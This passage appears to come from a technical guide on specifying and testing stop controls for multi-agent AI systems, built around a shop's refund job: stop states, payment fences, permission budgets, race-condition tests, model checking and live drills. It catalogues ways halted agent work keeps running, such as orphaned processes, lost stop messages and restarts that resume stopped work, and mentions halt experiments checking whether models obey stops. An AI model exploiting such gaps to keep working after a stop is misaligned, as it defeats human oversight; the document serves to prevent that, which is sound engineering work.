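The rules refer to starts and effects because a task's status can be misleading. *Nexus* (2026), which presents a system for running agents across several kinds of machine, tested this with a task of twelve stages. Each stage waited 200 milliseconds and then wrote a record. The researchers cancelled the task after the third record. Versions that checked for cancellation before each write stopped there, while versions without the check wrote all nine remaining records, even though the system also listed them as cancelled.

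The builder should also note how well they have tested each rule. Joshi does this for the 83 clauses of a harness checklist, of which 56 had passed a test, 12 rested on reasoning or partial evidence, and 15 were unresolved or false.

### From running to stopped

Published designs each cover part of what a stop needs. Sharma and Shah separate "terminated", for work that somebody stopped on purpose, from "failed", for work that may be retried, so that stopped work isn't retried automatically. But their design goes straight from "executing" to "terminated", with no state for a stop in progress. Zhu and Wang include such a state, called "draining". The refund job also needs a state for missing evidence.

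| State | What is true | What can come next |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Work in the scope may start and have effects | Finished, when all of it has ended; Stopping, when the harness accepts a stop |
| Stopping | Nothing new may start, but some work or evidence is outstanding | Stopped, when the evidence is complete; Unknown, if evidence is missing at the time limit |
| Stopped | Nothing in the scope can have a further effect, and unfinished items are on hold | Running, if an authorised person resumes the job; Discarded, if that person cancels the rest; Unknown, if a late effect appears |
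| Unknown | The harness can't confirm that the work has stopped | Stopped, when the missing evidence arrives |
| Finished or Discarded | No work remains | Nothing |

If the harness detects that something is still running at the time limit, the job stays in Stopping and the harness alerts a person. Work that is still running is a worse problem than missing evidence, and someone needs to act on it.

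An authorised person can resume the items with known outcomes even while another item's outcome is unknown. Otherwise, an email company that never replied could permanently block 76 legitimate refunds. Discarded items stay on record, as cancelled subtasks do in *Multi-Agent Computer Use*, so that a later summary can leave them out deliberately.

### When two events collide

A subagent may be halfway through starting when the stop arrives. The harness should save the new subagent's ID and job number before starting it, in the same database transaction that checks whether the job is still running. If that transaction comes before the stop, the subagent is in *S* and the stop applies to it. If the transaction comes after the stop, the harness refuses to start the subagent.

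Starting a subagent can still fail partway. When OpenClaw can't tell whether it registered a new subagent, it keeps the ID and tries to cancel the subagent. If that fails, it retries at most once, then continues to count the subagent toward the limit on running subagents. Under the refund job's specification, a subagent like this would put the job in Unknown.

If an impatient user presses stop again, Zhu and Wang's protocol returns the record of the first stop and can't create another. A second press must also not restart the grace period. Otherwise, with a 15-second period, a user who pressed the button every ten seconds would keep the subagents running. A second stop with a wider scope adds to the work being stopped, and the work covered by the first stop keeps its earlier deadline. A "stop now" command can shorten the grace period, but no command can lengthen it.

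If the second stop arrives during cleanup, the subagent should finish saving its records unless it receives "stop now" or the cleanup reaches its own time limit. Only the steps in *C* count as cleanup. Stops also need care when a subagent is waiting to retry a failed request, because Joshi found that a harness can mistake the stop for another failure and might then retry the request or switch to a backup model.

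Refund 121 may reach the payment service just as the fence takes effect. Two machines' clocks can differ by more than the time between these events, so the order in the payment service's own log determines whether the refund arrived before the fence took effect.

The whole job can also seem to finish just as the stop arrives. If the last refund goes out at second 500 and the user types "stop" a moment later, the agent shouldn't reply "nothing to stop", because the email is still due in the morning and the job isn't Finished until it has been sent. A stop also shouldn't relabel completed work. When OpenClaw stops a command that a finished subagent left running, it still lists the subagent's own result as completed.

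If the harness crashes during the stop, it has to read the saved stop before it resumes anything. Joshi warns that if the marker a harness uses to find interrupted work remains after a deliberate stop, the restart continues what the person stopped. A job that was in Stopping returns to Stopping with its original deadline, and the harness sends its instructions to the services again.

After a crash, the harness should also mark any payment call that never started "not run". Joshi's harness labelled such calls "unknown", so the shop would have to investigate refunds that never began.

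### How long the fence may take

The time limit for the fence depends on how many extra refunds the shop can tolerate after the user's command. Let *n* be the number of workers, *r* the number of refunds that each pays per second, and *D* the delay in seconds between the command and the moment when payments end. The expected number of extra refunds is

*n* × *r* × *D*

Suppose the stop command takes 10 seconds to reach the parent and another 10 to reach the four subagents, which need 5 more to act on it. If each subagent issues 0.1 refunds per second, the shop should expect 4 × 0.1 × 25 = 10 extra refunds during the 25-second delay. At $30 each, they would cost $300.

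If the shop tolerates one extra refund, the delay can be at most 1 / (4 × 0.1) = 2.5 seconds. A command that passes from agent to agent is too slow for that, so the harness has to send the stop straight to the payment service.

One refund is only the average, though. If the four subagents started together, they also issue refunds together, once every 10 seconds, so a 2.5-second window catches all four refunds a quarter of the time and none otherwise. To guarantee at most one, the payment service can accept this job's refunds at least 2.5 seconds apart and put up the fence in less than 2.5 seconds. This spacing barely slows the job, because the four subagents average one refund every 2.5 seconds anyway.

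Nested subagents increase both the number of workers and the delay. Suppose each of the four subagents starts two helpers that pay refunds at the same rate, and the command needs another 10 seconds to reach them. The expected number is the sum over both levels:

(4 × 0.1 × 25) + (8 × 0.1 × 35) = 10 + 28 = 38

With a fence at the payment service, the extra level adds no delay, but with 12 workers the stop must still take effect within about 0.8 seconds to allow at most one extra refund. A specification should therefore also cap the number of agents that can pay refunds. By default, OpenClaw allows five active subagents per session, nested up to five levels deep, which in principle permits 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 subagents. At 0.1 refunds per second each, they would pay all 80 unfinished refunds in about a fifth of a second.

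*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) proposes that each permission cover a fixed number of operations, after which the agent must ask for a new one. An agent that has lost its authority can then perform only the operations left in its current permission, regardless of speed.

Parakhin simulated an agent that performs 100 operations per tick, the simulation's unit of time, and withdrew its permission at the start.

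| How the agent loses its permission | Operations after the withdrawal |
|---|---|
| The permission expires after 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| The agent checks its permission every 23 ticks | 2,400 |
| A message reaches the agent after 5 ticks | 500 |
| The permission covers 50 operations | 50 |

The simulated agent worked at a constant speed, so these results only confirm the arithmetic. The advantage also disappears for slow agents. In a second scenario, with ten slower agents in a three-level delegation chain, the message allowed about 15 operations on average, while the operation limit allowed about 32.

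Each agent has its own allowance, so the allowances add up. If each of the four refund subagents had permission for 5 refunds at a time, up to 20 could go out after the stop. An allowance of one refund is the same as checking at every payment, which the fence already does. A larger allowance is still useful as a backup for services that can't check every request.

### The specification for the refund job

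| Item | What the shop has decided |
|---|---|
| In scope | The parent, the four subagents, all unfinished refunds, the export script and the scheduled email |
| Out of scope | The shop's other agents, the Monday stock report, and the order agent's cases at the fraud checker |
| Commands | "Stop" holds this job. "Stop now" does the same with no grace period. "Stop all agents" holds every agent the shop runs |
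| Bare "stop" | The same as "Stop" for this job, after which the harness asks what to cancel |
| Who may stop | The user, any customer service clerk, the engineer on duty and the automatic refund alert. Only the owner and the engineer may stop all agents |
| New work | The harness refuses new subagents, tool calls and queue items as soon as it has saved the stop |
| Payments | The payment service refuses the old epoch within 2 seconds of the command. It accepts this job's refunds at least 2.5 seconds apart, from at most four subagents |
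| Refunds in progress | A refund that the service has accepted goes ahead. If the charge for an exchange has gone through, the matching refund may follow |
| Subagents | They have 15 seconds to save the state of their current request. The harness then ends them by force |
| Waiting refunds | They stay in the queue on hold, and no worker may take them |
| Export script | The harness freezes it within 2 seconds. If the user cancels it, it has 5 seconds to delete its partial file before the harness kills it |
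| Scheduled email | The harness withdraws it from the email company and keeps the text. If the company hasn't confirmed this by 7:00, an hour before the email is due, the harness alerts the engineer |
| Cleanup allowed | Saving records and deleting the partial export. No new payments, charges or emails |
| Report | Within 60 seconds, the numbers of refunds paid, refused, on hold and unknown, and the state of the export and the email |
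| If the limit passes | The harness reports "unknown" for missing evidence. If anything is still running, it alerts the engineer |
| Who may resume | The user or the manager. Silence and unrelated messages never resume the job |
| Before resuming | Someone has corrected the cause and checked the uncertain refunds with the payment company. The remaining refunds get a new epoch, and the first five go out as a test |
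| Out of reach | Refunds that the payment service has already accepted, and emails that have already gone out |

At second 300, this specification would leave the 76 waiting refunds on hold and the export frozen. Of the 4 refunds in progress, any that the payment service had already accepted would go ahead. The service would accept at most one more before the fence and refuse the rest.

Another owner could reasonably change many of these choices. A shop whose refunds average $3 might accept ten extra refunds and do without the spacing. Some shops would let each subagent finish its current refund, paying up to 4 more customers so that fewer refunds have uncertain outcomes. An owner could also mark the export as independent and let it finish. If the email tells 120 customers that their money is on its way, sending it to those customers may be better than holding it. In a shop with one employee,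 the same person has to stop and resume the job.

A bare "stop" could also mean something different in other kinds of work. A programmer who interrupts a coding agent dozens of times a day to correct it may want "stop" to end only the current step, and a separate command to end the background agents. That is reasonable if the screen shows what is still running.

Other parts of the specification are much harder to justify changing. Every owner should keep the rule that the harness saves a stop before acknowledging it, because otherwise a crash can erase the stop. Every owner should also keep the rules that a timeout never counts as success and that only a person can restart stopped work.

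## Testing that the specification holds

Only tests can show whether an agent system follows its stop specification. But *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026), a study of the tests in existing agent systems, found that inadequate testing of the harness is widespread.

### What to measure

The rules in the specification lead to five measurements.

| Measurement | What counts | Where to look | Limit for the refund job |
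|---|---|---|---|
| Late effects | Refunds or emails in scope that land after the report "stopped" | The payment service's log and the email company's records | 0 |
| Orphans | Subagents, threads and processes in scope that are still working after the report | The operating system's process table, the trace, and queue items that a worker has taken | 0 |
| Time until quiescent | The time from the saved stop until nothing in scope can have an effect | The last relevant entry in any log, once every fence is up | 60 seconds |
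| Work wrongly stopped | Jobs outside the scope that the stop ended, paused or delayed | The output of other jobs that run during the test | 0 |
| False reports | Reports of "stopped" while something in scope could still have an effect | The report's position among all the other events | 0 |

A test should not use the status label on the screen as evidence that work has stopped. The harness sets that label from its own records, so the label can change when the harness abandons a piece of work, even if the work continues. The release notes in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.144* describe a background session that showed "stopped" after the user had restarted it, and some shell commands that stayed "Running" after their processes had exited.

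ConnectOnion learned the same lesson from its 120-second command. Its new test starts a real child process, records its process ID, sends the same interrupt as the Stop button, and checks that the process no longer exists.

A trace, which is a timed record of model requests, tool calls and subagents, is more useful than a label but has a similar weakness. AI in Testing Daily suggests that a child task's entry in the trace should close within 500 milliseconds of a cancellation. But the harness can close that entry while a payment thread keeps running. The trace helps find work that started after the stop, but only the payment service's log shows whether a refund went through.

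The test should number all events in one list as they arrive, because comparing clock times can mislead. Joshi warns of tests that treat an event as coming after the stop when both happened in the same millisecond.

### From a scripted agent to a real model

The early tests don't need a language model because a script supplies the model's replies, as in Khan's tests. Stand-ins for the payment and email companies record what they receive.

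Joshi's stop test uses one scripted agent. It holds a scripted reply open and sends the stop at a chosen moment: before the request goes out, halfway through the reply, while an approval request is open, during a slow hook (a small program the harness runs at a set point), during a tool call, or while the harness waits to retry. After each stop, no new tool or model request may start and no child process may remain.

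**Parallel branches.** The next test runs four subagents at once, with one waiting for approval and another about to make a payment. The stop command has to reach both.

**Nested subagents.** In this test, each subagent starts a helper. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start*, a guide to an agent framework, explains that cancellation affects only the top agent unless the builder adds the `WithRecursive()` setting. A test without subagents would not reveal that this setting was missing.

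AI in Testing Daily gives a simple test for a tool that ignores cancellation. The tool waits three seconds before writing to a test database, and the test cancels the job after one second. The test then watches the database and the process table for four seconds. It passes only if no write appears and every child process ends.

The export script uses `setsid` to start its compressor as a detached process, so the test has to look for the compressor by its own process ID. In *Terminal leaks runninng processes when canceled*, a user of the coding tool Cursor documented processes that kept running after a cancellation by attaching process lists from before and after it.

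This test checks that a stop survives a restart. It kills the harness just after the harness saves the stop, again after the fence goes up, and again just before the report. After each restart, the job must return to Stopping. This fault occurs in practice. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* lists a fix for replies that ran again when the session restarted, even though users had stopped them at a permission prompt.

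**A lost stop message.** The test drops the stop message to subagent 3, delivers it twice, or delays it by 20 seconds. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that testers cause such faults on purpose because many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for. The fence should still block subagent 3's payments, and the harness should detect that subagent 3 hasn't confirmed the stop. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that can insert faults between agents, in model requests and in tool calls. The tool records matching traces with and without the fault, but the user has to compare them by hand.

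**Real models.** Tests with real models come last because they are slow, cost money and vary from run to run. They are still necessary because models do things that nobody thought to script. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a control system for agents on a supercomputer, in which real agents exposed six defects that no scripted job had revealed. In one, an agent ran a text-processing command without naming a file, so the command waited forever for typed input. Two agent programs kept running for 941 and 1,461 seconds after giving their final replies.

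In the same tests, all 16 agents paused 7.8 to 7.9 seconds after the researchers attacked the system, as their 10-second permissions ran out. At the refund job's speed, about 3 more refunds would go through during that delay.

A test with real models also needs runs without a stop command. Munirathinam included them in the halt experiments, because a model that has finished its task looks the same as one that obeyed. It also helps to record separately whether the model mentioned the stop and whether it acted on it.

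A builder can borrow parts of this sequence from existing tests. A single command recalculates the published results of Khan's framework tests from the saved data. The tests for CLI Agent MCP Server, which runs command-line agents as tools, use a fake command to check for both kinds of mistake. After a cancellation, the command must have ended, but the server must still be running and able to answer the next request. InterruptBench, by Zou and colleagues, is a starting point for testing requests that users change midway. None of these covers a queue, a scheduled email and a shared helper together, so the shop has to write that test itself.

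*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* also offers HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests from descriptions of the data, conditions and interactions that each part of the harness expects. These descriptions could include the six stop rules, although a person should check that the resulting tests can fail.

### One full test of the refund job

The following test deliberately creates a race. Refund 122 reaches the payment service just before the fence goes up, but its epoch is checked just after. The test clock lets the programs skip long waits.

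```
test "refund 122 arrives as the fence goes up":
    shop   = start_test_shop(model = scripted, clock = test_clock)
    orders = shop.start_order_job()                 # outside the scope
    hold   = shop.payment_service.hold(refund = 122,

at = "just before the epoch check")
    job    = shop.start_refund_job(requests = 200, subagents = 4,
                                   export = yes, email = "08:00 tomorrow")

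    hold.wait_until_reached(limit = 600 s)          # otherwise the test fails
    shop.user_types("stop")
    shop.payment_service.wait_for_epoch(8, limit = 2 s)
    hold.release()                                  # refund 122 carries a 7

    report = shop.wait_for_report(limit = 60 s)
    require job.subagent_processes == 0
    require job.export.is_frozen
    shop.restart_all_workers()
    test_clock.move_to("09:00 tomorrow")

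    # "log" is one numbered list of events from the whole test shop
    require log has "refund 122 refused"
    require log.after("stop saved") has no start in job except cleanup   # rule 1
    require log.after("epoch 8") has no refund accepted for job          # rule 2
    require log.after("report") has no payment or email for job          # rule 3
    require orders.finished == orders.expected                           # rule 4
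    require report.status == "stopped"                                   # rule 5
    require report.paid == payment_company.count_paid(job)
    require report.paid + report.refused
            + report.on_hold + report.unknown == 200
    require job.state == "Stopped" and queue.taken_from(job) == 0        # rule 6
```

The restart and the jump to the next morning are there to catch refunds left in the queue and the scheduled email.

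A matching test should release refund 122 before the user types "stop". The refund must then go through, and the report must count it as paid. Without this test, a payment service that refused every refund would pass the check on refund 122.

### Why random timing misses races

Suppose a bug in the payment service makes it wait 5 milliseconds between checking the epoch and recording the refund as sent. A stop during that gap lets a refund through after the fence. Each refund takes 10 seconds, so a stop at a random moment has a 1 in 2,000 chance (0.005 / 10) of landing in a given subagent's gap.

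The chance of hitting it at least once in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)ⁿ

If each try has a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting the timing window that exposes a fault, 30 tries give a 1.5% chance of hitting it at least once. The chance rises to about 63% after 2,000 tries and 95% after about 6,000, which take almost 17 hours at 10 seconds each. If a fault appears only when two independent windows of this size coincide, the chance per try falls to 1 in 4 million.

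The `hold` in the test avoids this problem. It is a barrier, a point in the code where the program waits until the test releases it. The dangerous order then occurs in every run, so one run can find the fault. To find this particular mistake, the barrier has to go between the check and the record, and the stop has to arrive while the refund waits there.

Joshi's scripted replies work similarly because the test decides when each reply continues. Joshi still repeats two of the moments, the open approval and the slow hook, thirty times each to find remaining races. One of Joshi's stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and Joshi never found the cause. Rerunning such a test until it passes could hide a race, because a rare failure may be the only visible sign of one.

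Model checking can find races that nobody thought to test with barriers. The builder describes the stop as a small set of states and allowed steps, and a program explores every order in which the steps can occur. Khan did this for SoundGate. The smallest version had 729 states, and the largest had about 75 million and took 29 minutes to check. The checker found that if a manager rejected an effect after it had gone out, SoundGate recorded it as both released and rejected.

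A model checker examines a description of the program, which may differ from the program itself. Khan therefore also used Loom, a tool that runs real code written in Rust and tries every possible order of steps between threads. To check whether the tests could detect mistakes, Khan planted five faults in the code. An exhaustive test that ran one operation at a time caught four. The fifth mattered only when a manager's decision and a cancellation arrived together, and only Loom caught it. This is good evidence that thorough testing of one operation at a time can still miss a fault in a stop.

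Deterministic simulation covers more of the system in less detail. It runs the harness, the subagents and the stand-in services under a simulated clock and network, and it generates all random choices from one starting number, called a seed. If a run with seed 4,117 produces a late refund, a programmer can replay the same sequence. If simulating a refund takes 10 milliseconds, the 6,000 tries take a minute instead of 17 hours.

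Making runs repeatable takes some work. Joshi requires three identical recordings of the same code before relying on them. Runs can differ when results are recorded in the order they finish, and two parts of a test set to different time zones can conflict around midnight. A simulation also leaves out whatever its author didn't model, such as a real payment company's delays.

### What a clean result proves

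Suppose the shop runs 300 independent trials and sees no failure. If stops failed 1% of the time, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The shop can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no more than about 1%. After *n* clean trials, the limit is roughly 3 / *n*, so showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 stops fail takes about 3,000 clean trials. For each model's 300 clean runs with SoundGate, Khan used a slightly more cautious formula, which gives a limit of 1.3%.

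Small tests with real models are weaker evidence than they seem. Munirathinam stopped six models from the harness. For any one of them, 20 runs without a failure, taken alone, rule out only failure rates above about 14%.

The limit also holds only under the test's conditions. With random timing, there is only a 14% chance that any of 300 trials hits the 5-millisecond window. The test could therefore easily find no failures even if a refund goes through every time a stop lands in that window. An attacker, or two programs whose timing happens to line up, could make stops land there much more often than they would by chance.

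The trials must also be independent. Running a fully deterministic test 300 times with the same seed repeats one trial, so 300 passes are no evidence about other orders of events. Varying the seed, the machine and the moment of the stop adds information. For a test with barriers, covering the possible orders matters more than the number of repetitions.

### Drills on the live system

Tests on a developer's machine leave out the people, real permissions and other companies involved in a real stop. tianpan.co's *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met* (2026) compares many stop controls to a fire extinguisher that was approved without anyone timing how long it takes to reach, which a drill would measure.

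The shop could start a real job that refunds one cent to each of 50 of its own test accounts, then trigger the refund alert without warning staff. It would record when the alert goes off, when a person acts, when the payment service starts refusing refunds and when the report arrives. If a clerk takes three minutes to find the stop button, making the fence faster won't help much.

A drill should also test the backup controls, one at a time. For example, with the ordinary stop button disabled, the engineer can withdraw the subagents' access to the payment tool. SANS, a security training organisation, asks companies when they last replaced all their credentials "for real rather than on paper", and teams that run agents can ask when they last carried out a stop for real.

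*Best Practices for Building Agents Recap*, from Arthur, a company that sells monitoring for agents, points out that other jobs may depend on the agent that a drill stops. The shop should list those jobs before the drill, start with a small batch and have someone ready to resume it. If nobody can produce the list, the shop learns before stopping anything that it doesn't know which jobs depend on the agent.

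### When to test again

A stop control can break without anyone noticing because normal work never uses it. Kelly, on the blog of the software company Waxell, gives the example of a framework upgrade that changes how the system registers subagents, so that a stop command no longer reaches them. In *After updating Cursor, it is no longer possible to terminate the processes*, a user reports that before an update they could end single processes and let the agent continue, but afterwards they could stop only the whole request. The user who had attached the process lists found the same leak in a later version.

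The scripted tests need few resources, so the shop can run them after every change to the harness, the framework or its settings. A new tool needs at least the tests for ignored cancellation and detached processes. A new model needs the tests with real models, even if the harness hasn't changed, because it may start more tools in parallel or use commands the old model never used. The shop should repeat the live drill on a schedule, perhaps every three months, and after any change of payment company.

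Tests also need to cover every way of running the agent. Joshi's harness could run directly or as a service for a separate window, but the default tests covered only the direct mode. In service mode, 32 recorded scenarios and six test files were failing unnoticed.

### How a test can pass by mistake

The easiest mistake in testing is to stop the agent at a convenient moment. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) tests a scripted agent that checks a stop flag before each step. The agent halts, but the test never sends the stop during a tool call.

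Hemingway's example keeps the flag in an environment variable, a named setting that a program receives when it starts, but Hemingway recommends a shared database or similar service for real use. A test that changes the variable from inside the agent's program passes, even though an administrator who changes it elsewhere can't stop an agent that is already running.

The choice of tool can also hide a fault. A test that uses only an asynchronous tool would miss the late effects Khan found with worker threads. The shop should test its actual payment tool with the retry settings it uses in production.

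Many tests also end too early. If the test software deletes its container as soon as the harness reports "stopped", it kills any orphaned subtask before that subtask can make a payment. The four-second watch in AI in Testing Daily's recipe would catch a three-second write but miss a retry after a minute. The test has to keep monitoring for longer than the longest delay in the system, or move a test clock past that delay.

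Tests on a quiet machine miss faults that appear only under load. The developers of gitnexus, an add-on for coding agents, found that Claude Code killed one of their hooks whenever it ran for more than 10 seconds, which happened on busy machines. The hook's child process survived each kill and kept using processor time, which slowed the next hook and made another kill more likely. One machine with 16 processor cores accumulated 114 orphaned processes.

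The builder can check the test itself by breaking the stop on purpose. The test of refund 122 must fail if the fence is switched off, if the harness loses the saved stop after a restart, or if the harness stops the order job along with the refunds. If the test still passes with one of these faults, its earlier passes were no evidence that the stop was free of that fault.
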